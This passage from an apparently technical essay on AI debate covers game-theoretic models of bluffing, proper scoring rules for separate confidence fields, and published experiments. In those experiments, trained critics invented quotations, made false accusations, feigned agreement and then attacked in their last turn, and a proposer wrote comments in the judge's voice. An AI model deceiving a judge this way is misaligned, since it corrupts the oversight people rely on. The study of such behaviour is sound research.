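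Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a simple case that also applies to confidence. Suppose an adviser knows the chance that a claim is true, every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and the adviser wants the judge's estimate to be 10 percentage points too high. The adviser can credibly report at most whether the chance is below or above 30%, which leads the judge to estimate 15% or 65%. An adviser whose claim has a 30% chance of being true wants the judge to estimate 40%, which is equally far from both estimates. Advisers with weaker claims prefer the lower estimate and those with stronger claims prefer the higher one, so none of them has a reason to lie.

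An adviser that wants to inflate the estimate by *b* can use *n* grades of confidence only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* < 1. It can use at most seven grades if it wants to add one percentage point (*b* = 0.01), and it cannot credibly report anything if it wants to add 25 points or more.

This adviser would do worse if the judge believed it too much, but a debater rewarded only for winning always wants to be believed more. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study senders who want the same outcome whatever the truth, such as lawyers seeking a favourable ruling. In an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, every message such a sender uses must serve it equally well, because otherwise it would send only the best one. If the judge has only two possible verdicts, "sure" and "unsure" must therefore win equally often, and the difference between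 them doesn't help the judge.

With more than two options, a receiver may still learn something. In one of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples, a lawmaker can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other is bad. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. A think tank knows which is good, but it values reform 2 twice as much as reform 1 and gets nothing if neither passes. If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would always recommend reform 2.

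Suppose instead that the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. This recommendation leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure that reform 2 is good, and indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. If the lawmaker responds by passing it half the time, the think tank does equally well by recommending either reform and has no reason to change. It has gained credibility by making its self-serving advice less reliable. This depends on the lawmaker's third option of doing nothing, which a judge who must pick one of two answers doesn't have.

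Debaters may also be able to credibly identify their own strongest point. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, show that an expert who wants the same outcome whatever the truth can still make credible comparisons. Wolitzky recounts their example of a seller with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. Saying which product is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie because either sale is worth the same. A debater that singles out one point also has to play down the others. A rewriter that gives every point equal emphasis could therefore remove information that debaters can credibly convey even when they care only about winning.

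But a debater's opponent reads the same comparison, so the debater may present a stronger point as its weakest to divert the opponent's attack. Wolitzky also doubts that equilibria of this kind are robust, because they require the sender to vary its messages with a truth it does not care about. Even a slight preference for one outcome could determine the message instead.

All these models assume that the receiver knows how the sender chooses its messages and interprets them correctly. They describe where behaviour settles without explaining how training gets there. In debate training, the judge is often a frozen model that never learns to discount bluffs, so bluffs can keep fooling it.

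The models imply that debaters' wording will stop being informative, but not that debaters will end up sounding certain. Whether they sound certain or hesitant depends on what the judge rewards. If a judge favoured modesty, debaters would learn to hedge everything.

### What could make bluffing costly

Competition between advisers does not guarantee honesty when nobody can check what they say. Wolitzky describes a case in which two advisers both know the truth, and the listener threatens to do something they would both hate if their reports disagree. This gives both a reason to be truthful. A judge in a zero-sum debate cannot make this threat, because any verdict that hurts one debater helps the other.

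An opponent can restrain bluffing only by pointing to something the judge can check. If one debater invents a quotation, the other can point to the original text. When a debater exaggerates their confidence, the opponent rarely has anything similar to show the judge, so bluffing about evidence is riskier than bluffing about confidence.

A record of past debates could also discourage bluffing. Lipnowski and Ravid cite a result by Best and Quigley that a patient sender facing a series of different receivers can, with a well-designed intermediary, do as well as if it could commit in advance to a way of reporting. However, a debater in training usually receives its whole reward at the end of each debate, so a bluff doesn't reduce its later rewards unless someone ties them to its record, for example by scoring its stated probabilities.

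### Whether honesty survives training

Debaters may have learned to admit doubt in earlier training, and in theory even a little honesty can help. Wolitzky describes an extension of Sobel and Crawford's model in which senders slightly dislike lying, or have a small chance of being honest whatever their interests. With some further assumptions, this selects the most informative of the possible equilibria. But it does not create new ones, so it doesn't help when the conflict of interest is too large for any informative equilibrium to exist.

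Experiments at Google DeepMind suggest that reward can quickly make a model less honest. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to act as an "Honest Broker" that put the truth first and confirmed correct solutions. But the critic's reward was highest when the judge rejected the solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded that solutions were correct, but late in training it rarely did. When another version of the prompt told the critic never to suggest that a solution was correct, the critic ended up behaving the same way.

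The judge's rewards also influenced the debaters more than their instructions did. Kenton and colleagues told the debater proposing solutions to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it sometimes gave itself away by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. With training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because a correct solution was the easier way to win.

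An instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a habit from long training, so these results do not show that all honesty would disappear. In the earlier example, confidence stayed useful to an ideal judge as long as some debaters were honest. But the two debaters in these experiments shared one set of weights, and copies of one model may all start bluffing at about the same time.

### What happened when researchers trained debaters

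In July 2026, researchers published training runs in which the critic learned to bluff. In each debate, a proposer wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, the critic attacked it, and a judge decided whether to accept it. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In a longer version, the proposer could reply, and the critic then spoke again.

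The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, saying that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the longer version, it also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps of this version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions. With Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

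The proposer's accuracy on new problems nevertheless kept rising. With the weak judge, it was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the known answers. This is possible because the proposer can learn from a judge that isn't right most of the time. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is then usually wrong about correct solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one.

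The researchers blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting the solution rejected, not for honesty, and always gave it the last word. They suggested penalising critics when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time.

The researchers were cautious about the rest of their results. The plotted runs used a single random seed, and they had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic. They also had not run enough comparisons to tell which parts of the debate helped. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think is why the researchers limited how much it could write while reasoning.

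Kenton and colleagues' own experiments, published in August 2026, had a better outcome. The debaters were based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When a proposer was trained without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell as it learned to fool the judge. For example, by 60% of the way through training, it was writing comments in the judge's voice in almost every solution. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the peak without a critic.

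The critic also spoke last in these debates, so speaking order alone cannot explain why the July critics fooled their judge. The judge's ability seems to matter more. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, put its claims in bold type and capitals, and easily swayed the judge.

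Giving the proposer a reply brought its accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. The proposer began using capitals and accusations too, so the debate was no more honest, but the judge started paying attention to the mathematics again. This supports the idea that an opponent can limit the damage from bluffing when there is something to check, even without stopping it.

Flattening would have removed only part of what these critics learned to do. A rewriter could delete the capitals and turn a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", as the normal judge's critic put it, into "a flaw". But an invented quotation would look at least as real in neutral prose. Neither set of experiments tested how much of the judge's error came from tone and how much from false claims.

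Kenton and colleagues accept, in their account of the work, that a critic may lie. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, whose job is to put the proposer's solution under as much pressure as possible. They keep only the proposer's first answer once training is over, so whether the critic's confidence was informative matters little as long as the proposer learned to be right. Informative confidence matters much more to someone who plans to run debates after training and rely on the verdicts.

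### More rounds without more honesty

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied similar incentives in July 2026 without training any models. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then simulated training by favouring the texts that a weaker judge scored highest. This method, known as best-of-N, shows what kinds of text a judge rewards, but only among texts the model would already write.

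On programming problems, favouring the solutions the judge liked best increased the judge's approval but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. The tests covered only 28 problems, so these differences between tasks may not hold more widely.

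The prompts told critics, and proposers defending their solutions, not to hedge and forbade them to concede. The judge therefore could not have learned much from their confidence, and most of the benefit must have come from the arguments. This is some of the best available evidence that a debate can still help a judge when everyone sounds sure. It does not show whether allowing honest hedges would have helped more.

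One of the published examples shows how a confident error can win. The problem asked for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point in a branching network. For a network with a centre and two end points, the program under debate gave 6. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. One critic wavered over its calculations, also arrived at 6 and concluded that the program was right in this case. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic declared that the answer was 4 and that this "definitively" refuted the program, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

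Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a success. The program was wrong, but so was the critic's own answer, and the judge evidently did not notice. The example shows that training could reward a critic for a confident miscalculation whenever the solution happens to be wrong. It cannot show that tone decided the result, because the critiques also differed in content.

Favouring the most effective critiques made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy overall. If this holds in real training, developers could train the proposer against a fixed critic, which would never learn to bluff. But the method could have missed a small benefit, and in preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, proposers that faced a fixed critic did no better than those with no critic. It is still unclear whether debate needs a critic trained to win.

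### Discounting confidence instead of ignoring it

If training makes confidence less reliable, a judge could ignore it or give it less weight. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) compares these options for decisions based on data that others can manipulate. Its examples include search engines, which rank websites designed to look more relevant than they are.

In terms of debate, suppose each debater has a natural level of confidence, η, which is how sure it would sound if it had nothing to gain. The judge wants to know this level. Debaters also differ in how readily they exaggerate, γ. If the judge puts weight β on expressed confidence, a debater expresses

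*x* = η + *m*βγ

where *m* measures how easy it is to exaggerate. The more weight the judge gives to confidence, the more debaters exaggerate. If they all did so equally, the judge could subtract the exaggeration. Because they differ, the judge cannot tell a debater that is sure from one that is good at sounding sure.

The judge's estimate is β*x* plus a constant that corrects for average exaggeration. If η and γ are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, the average squared error is

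(1 − β)² + *m*²β⁴

The first term is the error from underusing real confidence, and the second is the error from believing exaggeration. The table compares four policies when *m* = 1, which is Frankel and Kartik's example, and when exaggerating is twice as easy:

| Judge's policy | Weight, *m* = 1 | Error, *m* = 1 | Weight, *m* = 2 | Error, *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts confidence fully | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 4.00 |
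| Keeps adjusting to the debaters | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Ignores confidence | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Suppose a judge repeatedly chooses the best weight to give debaters' expressed confidence based on their current behavior, and the debaters respond each time. When *m* = 1, this process settles at a weight of 0.68. The judge does better by committing to a slightly lower weight. A small reduction barely worsens its judgments, because 0.68 was already the best weight for that text, and it makes the text more informative because debaters exaggerate less.

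The judge has to stick to this lower weight even when it looks too low. At a weight of 0.59, debaters exaggerate so little that their confidence would justify a weight of 0.74. If the judge raised the weight, the debaters would exaggerate more. A frozen judge has an advantage because it cannot change its policy during training.

Flattening sets the weight to zero. In this model, zero is never the best weight if *m* is finite, and in both examples it produces more than twice the error of the best weight. Flattening can still be better than trusting confidence fully, as when *m* = 2.

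However, Frankel and Kartik assume that exaggeration gets harder the further it goes. As exaggeration gets easier, *m* grows and the best weight falls towards zero. If sounding sure has no downside and debaters will exaggerate without limit, giving their confidence any weight gains little. The case for discounting confidence instead of flattening it therefore depends on whether anything restrains bluffing, such as an opponent who can expose it or some honesty that survives training.

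The model also simplifies by measuring the accuracy of an estimate, whereas a debate judge has to pick a side, and by covering only policies that give the same weight to every level of confidence. It also lets debaters exaggerate without limit, but nobody can sound surer than certain. If training pushes every debater to claim certainty, the judge cannot recover their real confidence by subtracting any amount. Frankel and Kartik show that a similar ceiling can itself be a reason to give manipulable data less weight.

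Trainers would find it hard to tell a language model to give confidence a weight of exactly 0.59, but they could approximate a partial weight. Kenton and colleagues average eight separate votes from their judge on each debate. Trainers could show the judge the original text for some of those votes and a flattened version for the rest. Debaters would then gain less from sounding sure, while honest confidence could still affect the result. No known experiment has tested this.

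The weight could also depend on the wording. Frankel and Kartik suggest giving less weight to data that are easiest to manipulate. In a debate, that would mean giving much less weight to "certainly" or capital letters than to hedges that hurt the debater who writes them.

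## A separate confidence field and how to score it

Giving a debater's stated confidence some weight works better than ignoring it only if something discourages bluffing. An opponent can rarely prove that a debater has overstated its confidence. But if the debater states its confidence as a number, trainers who know the right answer can penalize overstatement.

This suggests moving confidence out of the prose. The rewriter still restates both sides in one neutral style, but debaters also enter a probability for each claim in a separate confidence field, which the rewriter copies unchanged. A debater that wrote "I am fairly sure the load figure is wrong, though I could not check the second table" would also enter, say, 75%. The judge would read "The load figure is wrong; the debater did not check the second table", with 75% beside it. The judge doesn't have to guess what "fairly sure" means,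 and neither debater can use tone to make its 75% look better than the other's.

A separate confidence field does not stop bluffing by itself, because a debater can enter 99% as easily as it can write "certainly". The debater's reward also has to depend on how accurate its confidence numbers turn out to be.

### Rules that reward honest probabilities

The obvious scoring rule rewards overconfidence. It gives a debater a score equal to its stated probability when the claim is true, and one minus that probability when the claim is false. A debater that is 70% sure scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average if it reports 70%, but 0.70 if it reports 100%. Training on this rule would teach it to report every belief above one half as certainty.

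Proper scoring rules avoid this. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters always expect a higher score from reporting what they believe than from reporting anything else. The best-known example is the Brier rule, which dates from 1950. If the debater reports *r*, its loss is (1 − *r*)² when the claim is true and *r*² when it is false. A debater that believes the claim with probability *p* therefore expects to lose

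*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The debater cannot change the first term on the right, which comes from its real uncertainty. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *r* = *p*. The debater that is 70% sure has an expected loss of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

Under the logarithmic rule, the score is ln *r* when the claim is true and ln(1 − *r*) when it is false. The expected score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), and its slope is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*). The slope is positive when *r* is below *p* and negative when *r* is above *p*, so the best report is again *p*.

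Barnes and Christiano saw the need for such a rule when they let debaters state probabilities. In their example, the honest probability of a claim is 98%, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge sides with whoever made the better forecast, the bluffer wins every time the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Scoring rules give a different result:

| | Reports 98% | Reports 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
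| Makes the better forecast | 2% of the time | 98% of the time |
| Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | −0.098 | −0.184 |
| Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the bluffer scores about 0.02 more than the honest debater when the claim is true but 5.3 less when it is false. Barnes and Christiano chose this kind of rule, and they would train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

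The Brier rule also favours the honest debater, but only by 0.0004, and even a small reward for winning would outweigh that. Multiplying the Brier loss by a large number would make the penalty big enough, but the honest debater's lead would still take longer to distinguish from chance. The lead would reach twice its standard error after about 800 such claims under the Brier rule and about 300 under the logarithmic rule.

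Under the logarithmic rule, a debater that reports 100% for a false claim receives an infinite penalty. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) mainly used the Brier rule for this reason, since 19% of the forecasts it studied were exactly 0% or 100%. Trainers could avoid this penalty by capping reports, but a cap can also protect bluffers. If trainers treated every report above 99% as 99%, the bluffer's expected score would rise to −0.102, almost equal to the honest debater's.

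### Why the better score should not win

Even with a proper scoring rule, awarding the debate to whoever scores better encourages debaters to overstate their confidence. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. By reporting more than 90%, the first forecaster would instead win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

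People do this in real competitions. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he also modelled what his competitors were likely to submit, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honest forecasting the single best choice if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner.

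The remedy is to reward each forecaster with their own score minus the average score of the others. Nobody can raise this reward by misreporting, because a forecaster's report does not affect anyone else's score. With two debaters, each would receive its own score minus its opponent's, which also keeps the game zero-sum. The debaters would have to enter their confidence numbers at the same time, or one could use its number to influence the other's.

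If there has to be a single winner, Witkowski and colleagues use these differences to set the odds of a lottery. With the Brier rule and two debaters, a debater's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between the opponent's loss and their own. In the 98% example, the honest debater would win 50.02% of the time instead of 2%, so bluffing would no longer help, but honesty would give only a tiny advantage.

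### When the debater also gains by winning

These rules assume that debaters care only about their scores. In AI debate they also earn a reward when the judge sides with them, and the judge may be more likely to do so if the number in the field is high. Suppose that the chance of winning rises by *k* for each unit of stated confidence, that winning pays *W*, and that the Brier loss has weight *L*. Apart from terms the report does not affect, the debater's expected reward is

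*Wkr* − *L*(*r* − *p*)²

This is highest when *Wk* = 2*L*(*r* − *p*), so the best report is

*r* = *p* + *Wk*/(2*L*)

Let *W* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, so raising the stated confidence from 50% to 100% adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning. If *L* = 1, the excess is 0.10, and a debater that is 70% sure reports 80%. If *L* = 5, the excess falls to 0.02, and the same debater reports 72%.

A judge who knows the excess can subtract it. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) confirm that one published constant can restore calibration under the Brier rule when the reward for a higher report rises linearly. Subtracting a constant leaves *k* unchanged, so it does not prompt further exaggeration. The correction is also easier here than in Frankel and Kartik's model, where people differed in how readily they exaggerated. Trainers set *W* and *L* themselves, and two copies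 of one model trained on the same reward should exaggerate by about the same amount.

Subtraction fails when debaters with different levels of confidence all report 100%. With an excess of 0.10, every debater that is at least 90% sure reports 100%, so the judge cannot tell 91% from 99%. With an excess of 0.02, this happens only from 98% upwards. The logarithmic rule avoids the problem because its excess is (*Wk*/*L*) × *r*(1 − *r*), which shrinks to zero as the report *r* approaches 100%. With *L* = 1, a debater that reports 90% is really 88.2% sure, and the judge can calculate the true confidence behind any other report in the same way.

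Trainers also have to measure the excess before anyone can subtract it. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of observations needed to detect an excess is proportional to the inverse square of its size. Detecting an excess of 2 points therefore takes about 25 times as many scored claims as detecting one of 10 points.

Judges often have to make a yes-or-no decision, and then the chance of winning may jump instead of rising steadily. Lovén and Tarkoma study an AI system that reports its confidence to get permission to act. If permission is worth *W*, the system will exaggerate by up to √(*W*/*L*) to reach the approval threshold. Someone who wants to approve exactly the actions that are more than 50% likely to succeed should therefore set the threshold at 0.5 + √(*W*/*L*).

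For a judge who accepts or rejects claims in this way, with *W* = 1 and *L* = 5, the bar is 94.7%. Every debater between 50% and 94.7% sure reports 94.7%, and the judge accepts all the claims it should and no others. But a 55% claim and a 90% claim now get the same report, so the judge can't distinguish them and no correction can recover the difference. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every strictly proper rule causes some pooling of different confidence levels into one report if the judge accepts exactly the claims it should. If *L* is less than 4, no bar works, because it would have to be above 100%. At *L* = 100 the bar falls to 60%, and only debaters between 50% and 60% sure exaggerate.

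Another approach is to cancel the incentive. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, they have a reason to predict rain. The mayor can restore honesty by adding a payment that offsets whatever the forecaster gains or loses from the choice of venue.

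Fully compensating a losing debater would remove its reason to argue well. But trainers who have measured *k* could instead offset just what the debater gains from its number, by deducting *Wk* × *r*. In the example, the deduction for reporting 90% would be 0.18, which is what the number adds to the debater's expected winnings. The best report would again be *p*, and better arguments would still increase the debater's expected winnings. If the trainers assumed *k* = 0.2 when it was really 0.3, the best report would still exceed *p* by 5 points at *L* = 1. Boutilier shows more generally that uncertainty about an expert's stake leaves a limited incentive to misreport, and that the limit depends on how large the uncertainty is.

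### What the number should describe

A debater could give one probability for its whole answer or one for each claim. A single probability is easier to score, because trainers need to know only the right answer, not whether each claim is true. But the judge can't tell from it which claims to check.

Asking for a probability on each claim lets a debater improve its score by choosing easy claims. If it honestly reports a probability *p*, its expected Brier loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a claim it is 50% sure of and about 0.01 for one it is 99% sure of. A debater could fill its case with statements such as "the bridge crosses a river" and score very well. Having both debaters report on the same claims, and rewarding each by the difference between their scores, removes this advantage because both can score well on easy claims.

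The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* centers the debate on the probabilities of individual claims. A prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. An estimator assigns a probability to each claim. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until it reaches something a person can judge directly.

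The prover is in effect betting against the estimator. If the estimator puts a claim at 90% and the prover says this is too low, the prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Suppose an argument has ten steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can put every step at 90%. Whichever step the prover bets on, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so its expected gain is zero. A prover therefore cannot profit on average from hiding a flaw so well that it cannot find the flaw itself.

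In each round before the last, the protocol compares the estimator's probability with the estimator's later estimates for the smaller claims, so a person has to settle only one small claim per debate. The guarantee is mathematical and assumes that training finds strategies close to the best ones. The paper also suggests that, in practice, researchers could estimate a model's uncertainty from repeated samples or token probabilities instead of asking the model for a number.

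### When to ask, and who sees the answer

Trainers can ask for the model's confidence before or after assigning sides. Asking before separates belief from advocacy, as with eyewitnesses at a first lineup, and can also remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a model states the probability of answer A before a coin toss decides whether it will defend A or B. Raising the number would help it win if it is assigned A and hurt it equally if it is assigned B. On average *k* is zero, so the model does best by reporting its real belief. This would not work if the model could choose its side, because it could raise the number for the answer it planned to defend.

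A confidence number reported early in a debate cannot reflect what the debater later learns from its opponent. Trainers could ask for a second number at the end of the debate, and the judge could give it less weight if it had moved towards the debater's own side for no apparent reason. No known experiment compares early and late confidence reports in adversarial debate.

Trainers could hide the field from the judge and use it only to calculate the reward. Then *k* is zero and the debater has no reason to exaggerate. Lovén and Tarkoma note that this restores honesty completely but is not an option for someone who wants to base the decision on the report. A judge who never sees the field is no better informed than one who reads flattened text, although training on the scores may still improve the debaters' calibration.

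Trainers could get around this by asking the judge for two verdicts. The judge would give the first after reading only the arguments, and the reward for winning would depend on that verdict alone. It would then see the confidence field and give a second verdict, which people would rely on. The stated confidence would therefore affect the final decision without affecting the debater's reward. This would fail if the debater had come to care about having its answer accepted even when no reward depended on it, since it would then care about the second verdict too.

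Showing the field in only some debates is a simpler compromise. If the judge saw it in a random half of them, *k* and the excess would both be half as large.

### How fine a scale

A scale of three or four grades would be easier for a judge to read than exact percentages, but it could lose information. Friedman and colleagues measured how much by rounding 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about world politics. They divided the probability scale into equal ranges, moved each forecast to the middle of its range, and recalculated the Brier losses. The table shows the average increase in loss. The superforecasters were the 2% of participants who had performed best in a given year.

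| Number of grades | Untrained individuals | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0.5% | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three | 5.9% | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two | 15.0% | 31.4% | 562.0% |

A few questions inflate the averages for superforecasters, but their median loss still rose by 10% with seven grades and 142% with two. Rounding hurt them most because their original losses were small and because it does the most damage to extreme forecasts that are right. An honest forecast of 98% has an expected loss of 0.0196. Rounding it to about 93% with seven grades raises that loss to 0.0222, and rounding it to 75% with two grades raises it to 0.0725.

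For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts to seven grades slightly improved the median result, presumably because many of those forecasts were too confident. Overconfident debaters might also lose little from such rounding. A model such as GPT-5.6-sol, which put almost every answer at 90% or above, would have nearly all its answers in the top grade, but the differences between those confidence levels held little information to begin with. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the forecasters were people predicting future events, with no opponent to beat.

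About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, although the forecasters could use any whole percentage. Five-point increments may therefore be fine enough for the middle of a debater's scale, but the ends need smaller ones. A debater that is 99.9% confident in each step of a thousand-step argument cannot report that in whole percentages, and rounding each step up to 100% would imply that the whole argument is certain.

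Coarser grades also change who exaggerates. With an excess of 2 points and seven equal grades, only debaters within 2 points of the next grade would gain by moving up. If beliefs are evenly spread, that is about 12% of debaters, because there are six boundaries between grades and 2 points below each. These debaters would overstate their confidence by a whole grade, while the rest would report the right one.

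### A debater assigned the wrong answer

Suppose a bridge is unsafe, and the rules assign one debater the answer "safe". Both debaters are copies of a model that is 95% sure the bridge is unsafe. If their confidence fields are honest, the debater defending "safe" reports 5%, its opponent reports 95%, and the judge can choose an answer from these numbers without reading the arguments. If the fields are dishonest, they may mislead the judge. There seems to be little reason to use both a debate and a confidence field.

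One reply is that a model can report its probability honestly and still be wrong. It may have misread the second table, and an opponent that points this out gives the judge information that neither copy's probability contained. This helps only if the opponent notices the error, which is less likely when it is a copy of the same model.

A stronger reply is that trainers can score the confidence field only on questions whose answers they eventually learn, while debate is meant for questions that nobody can check directly. A model that has learned to report its confidence honestly when trainers know the answer may not do so when they don't. The judge can at least test the arguments, so the judge should not let the field replace them on questions where the model's honesty is least certain.

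Even on questions that trainers can score, the debater defending "safe" may not report its confidence honestly. If the judge sides with it whenever its number reaches 50%, reporting 50% instead of an honest 5% raises its expected penalty by 0.45² × *L*, or about 0.2*L*, while winning adds 1 to its reward. The debater will therefore lie unless *L* is at least about 5. Debaters assigned the wrong side are a good test of the scoring because they have the most to gain from a false number.

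The problem is less serious if the field covers separate claims rather than the final answer. An honest debater defending "safe" can give high probabilities to the claims that the steel meets the standard and that inspectors approved the foundations, but it has to give a low one to the claim that the load figure is right, so the judge knows where to look. The debater has an incentive to omit that claim, so the opponent should be able to demand a probability for any claim the case depends on.

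Designers can also avoid assigning sides. In Irving and colleagues' original debate game, each debater picks its own answer. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the prover chooses the answer and the estimator only assigns probabilities, so neither has to defend an answer it believes is wrong.

If sides are assigned, the two-verdict arrangement keeps the field from replacing the debate, because the judge has to reach a verdict from the arguments before seeing it. The field can also flag debates that someone should examine more closely. If the judge chooses "safe" and the fields then show that both copies are 95% sure the bridge is unsafe, either the model is mistaken or a bad argument persuaded the judge.

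## Tests of exchanged and scored probabilities

No known experiment has added a scored confidence field to a debate between models trained to win. The closest tests come from cooperative debate, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The models share the goal of a correct answer, so none is at a disadvantage for changing its own. There is usually no separate judge, and the group's final answer is the one most models give in the last round.

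### Copies of one model that share their confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran debates among five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. In each of five rounds, every copy gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, and from the second round on it could read what the others had written. Zhu and colleagues had first trained the models to report their confidence, using the logarithmic scoring rule, and then to revise their answers, with a large reward for being right and a smaller one for accurate confidence.

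In theory, the same debate without confidence does not change the copies' belief in the right answer on average. Suppose each copy keeps a count for every possible answer and adds one whenever a copy gives that answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count. If every copy has a 60% chance of being right, about 60% of the new votes go to the right answer, and the average belief in it stays at 60%.

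Now suppose each copy adds the stated confidence to the tally instead of adding one. If its belief in the right answer is *p*, the new belief is

*p*′ = (*Sp* + *Cq*) / (*S* + *C*)

where *S* is the size of the tally so far, *C* is the total confidence stated in the round, and *q* is the share of that confidence behind the right answer. The belief therefore moves from *p* towards *q*. If right answers carry an average confidence of 8 and wrong ones 4, *q* is roughly (0.6 × 8) / (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4) = 75%, and the debate helps. If both carry the same confidence, *q* is about 60% and nothing changes. If wrong answers carry 8 and right ones 4, *q* is about 43% and the debate makes the group worse.

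Zhu and colleagues use this model to derive a theorem that belief in the right answer rises on average if confidence correlates with correctness. Their proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, so correlation alone is not quite enough. The result does hold if confidence is more likely to exceed any given level when an answer is right than when it is wrong. But the two sides in the dispute over flattening disagree about whether a debater's confidence tracks the truth in this way. The theorem also assumes that the models weigh one another's answers in proportion to stated confidence, which real readers may not do.

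Training made the premise true for these models. On hard questions, the AUROC of Qwen's stated confidence rose from 0.576 to 0.754, and Llama's rose from 0.644 to 0.763, about the same as the invented honest debater's 0.75. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, so they had mainly learned to report information they already had. Asking a model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agreed worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.85.

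On ordinary training questions, the models were usually right and gave a confidence of 10, which left the scoring rule little to reward or penalize. Zhu and colleagues therefore had to switch to questions that the models answered correctly about half the time.

### How much the confidence contributed

The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Zhu and colleagues did not use in training. For the "varied start", they sampled ten answers and began the debate with five that differed as much as possible.

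| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 33.5% | 29.0% |
| Debate without confidence | 33.9% | 31.6% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| Varied start, trained without the confidence reward | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| Varied start, trained with the confidence reward | 36.1% | 35.2% |

Across two models and six tests, debate with trained confidence beat majority vote in 11 of 12 comparisons, though often by less than two points. But the majority vote came from models without the extra training, so these comparisons can't separate the benefit of confidence from the benefit of practice at revising answers.

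The version trained without the confidence reward is a better baseline than majority vote for measuring the reward's effect, because it also learned to pick the best answer from the group's. On GPQA, it came within 0.8 points of the full method for Qwen and 0.2 for Llama, or about four questions and one question out of 448. Averaged over all six tests, the confidence reward added about 2 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The reward probably helped, but less than the comparison with majority vote suggests.

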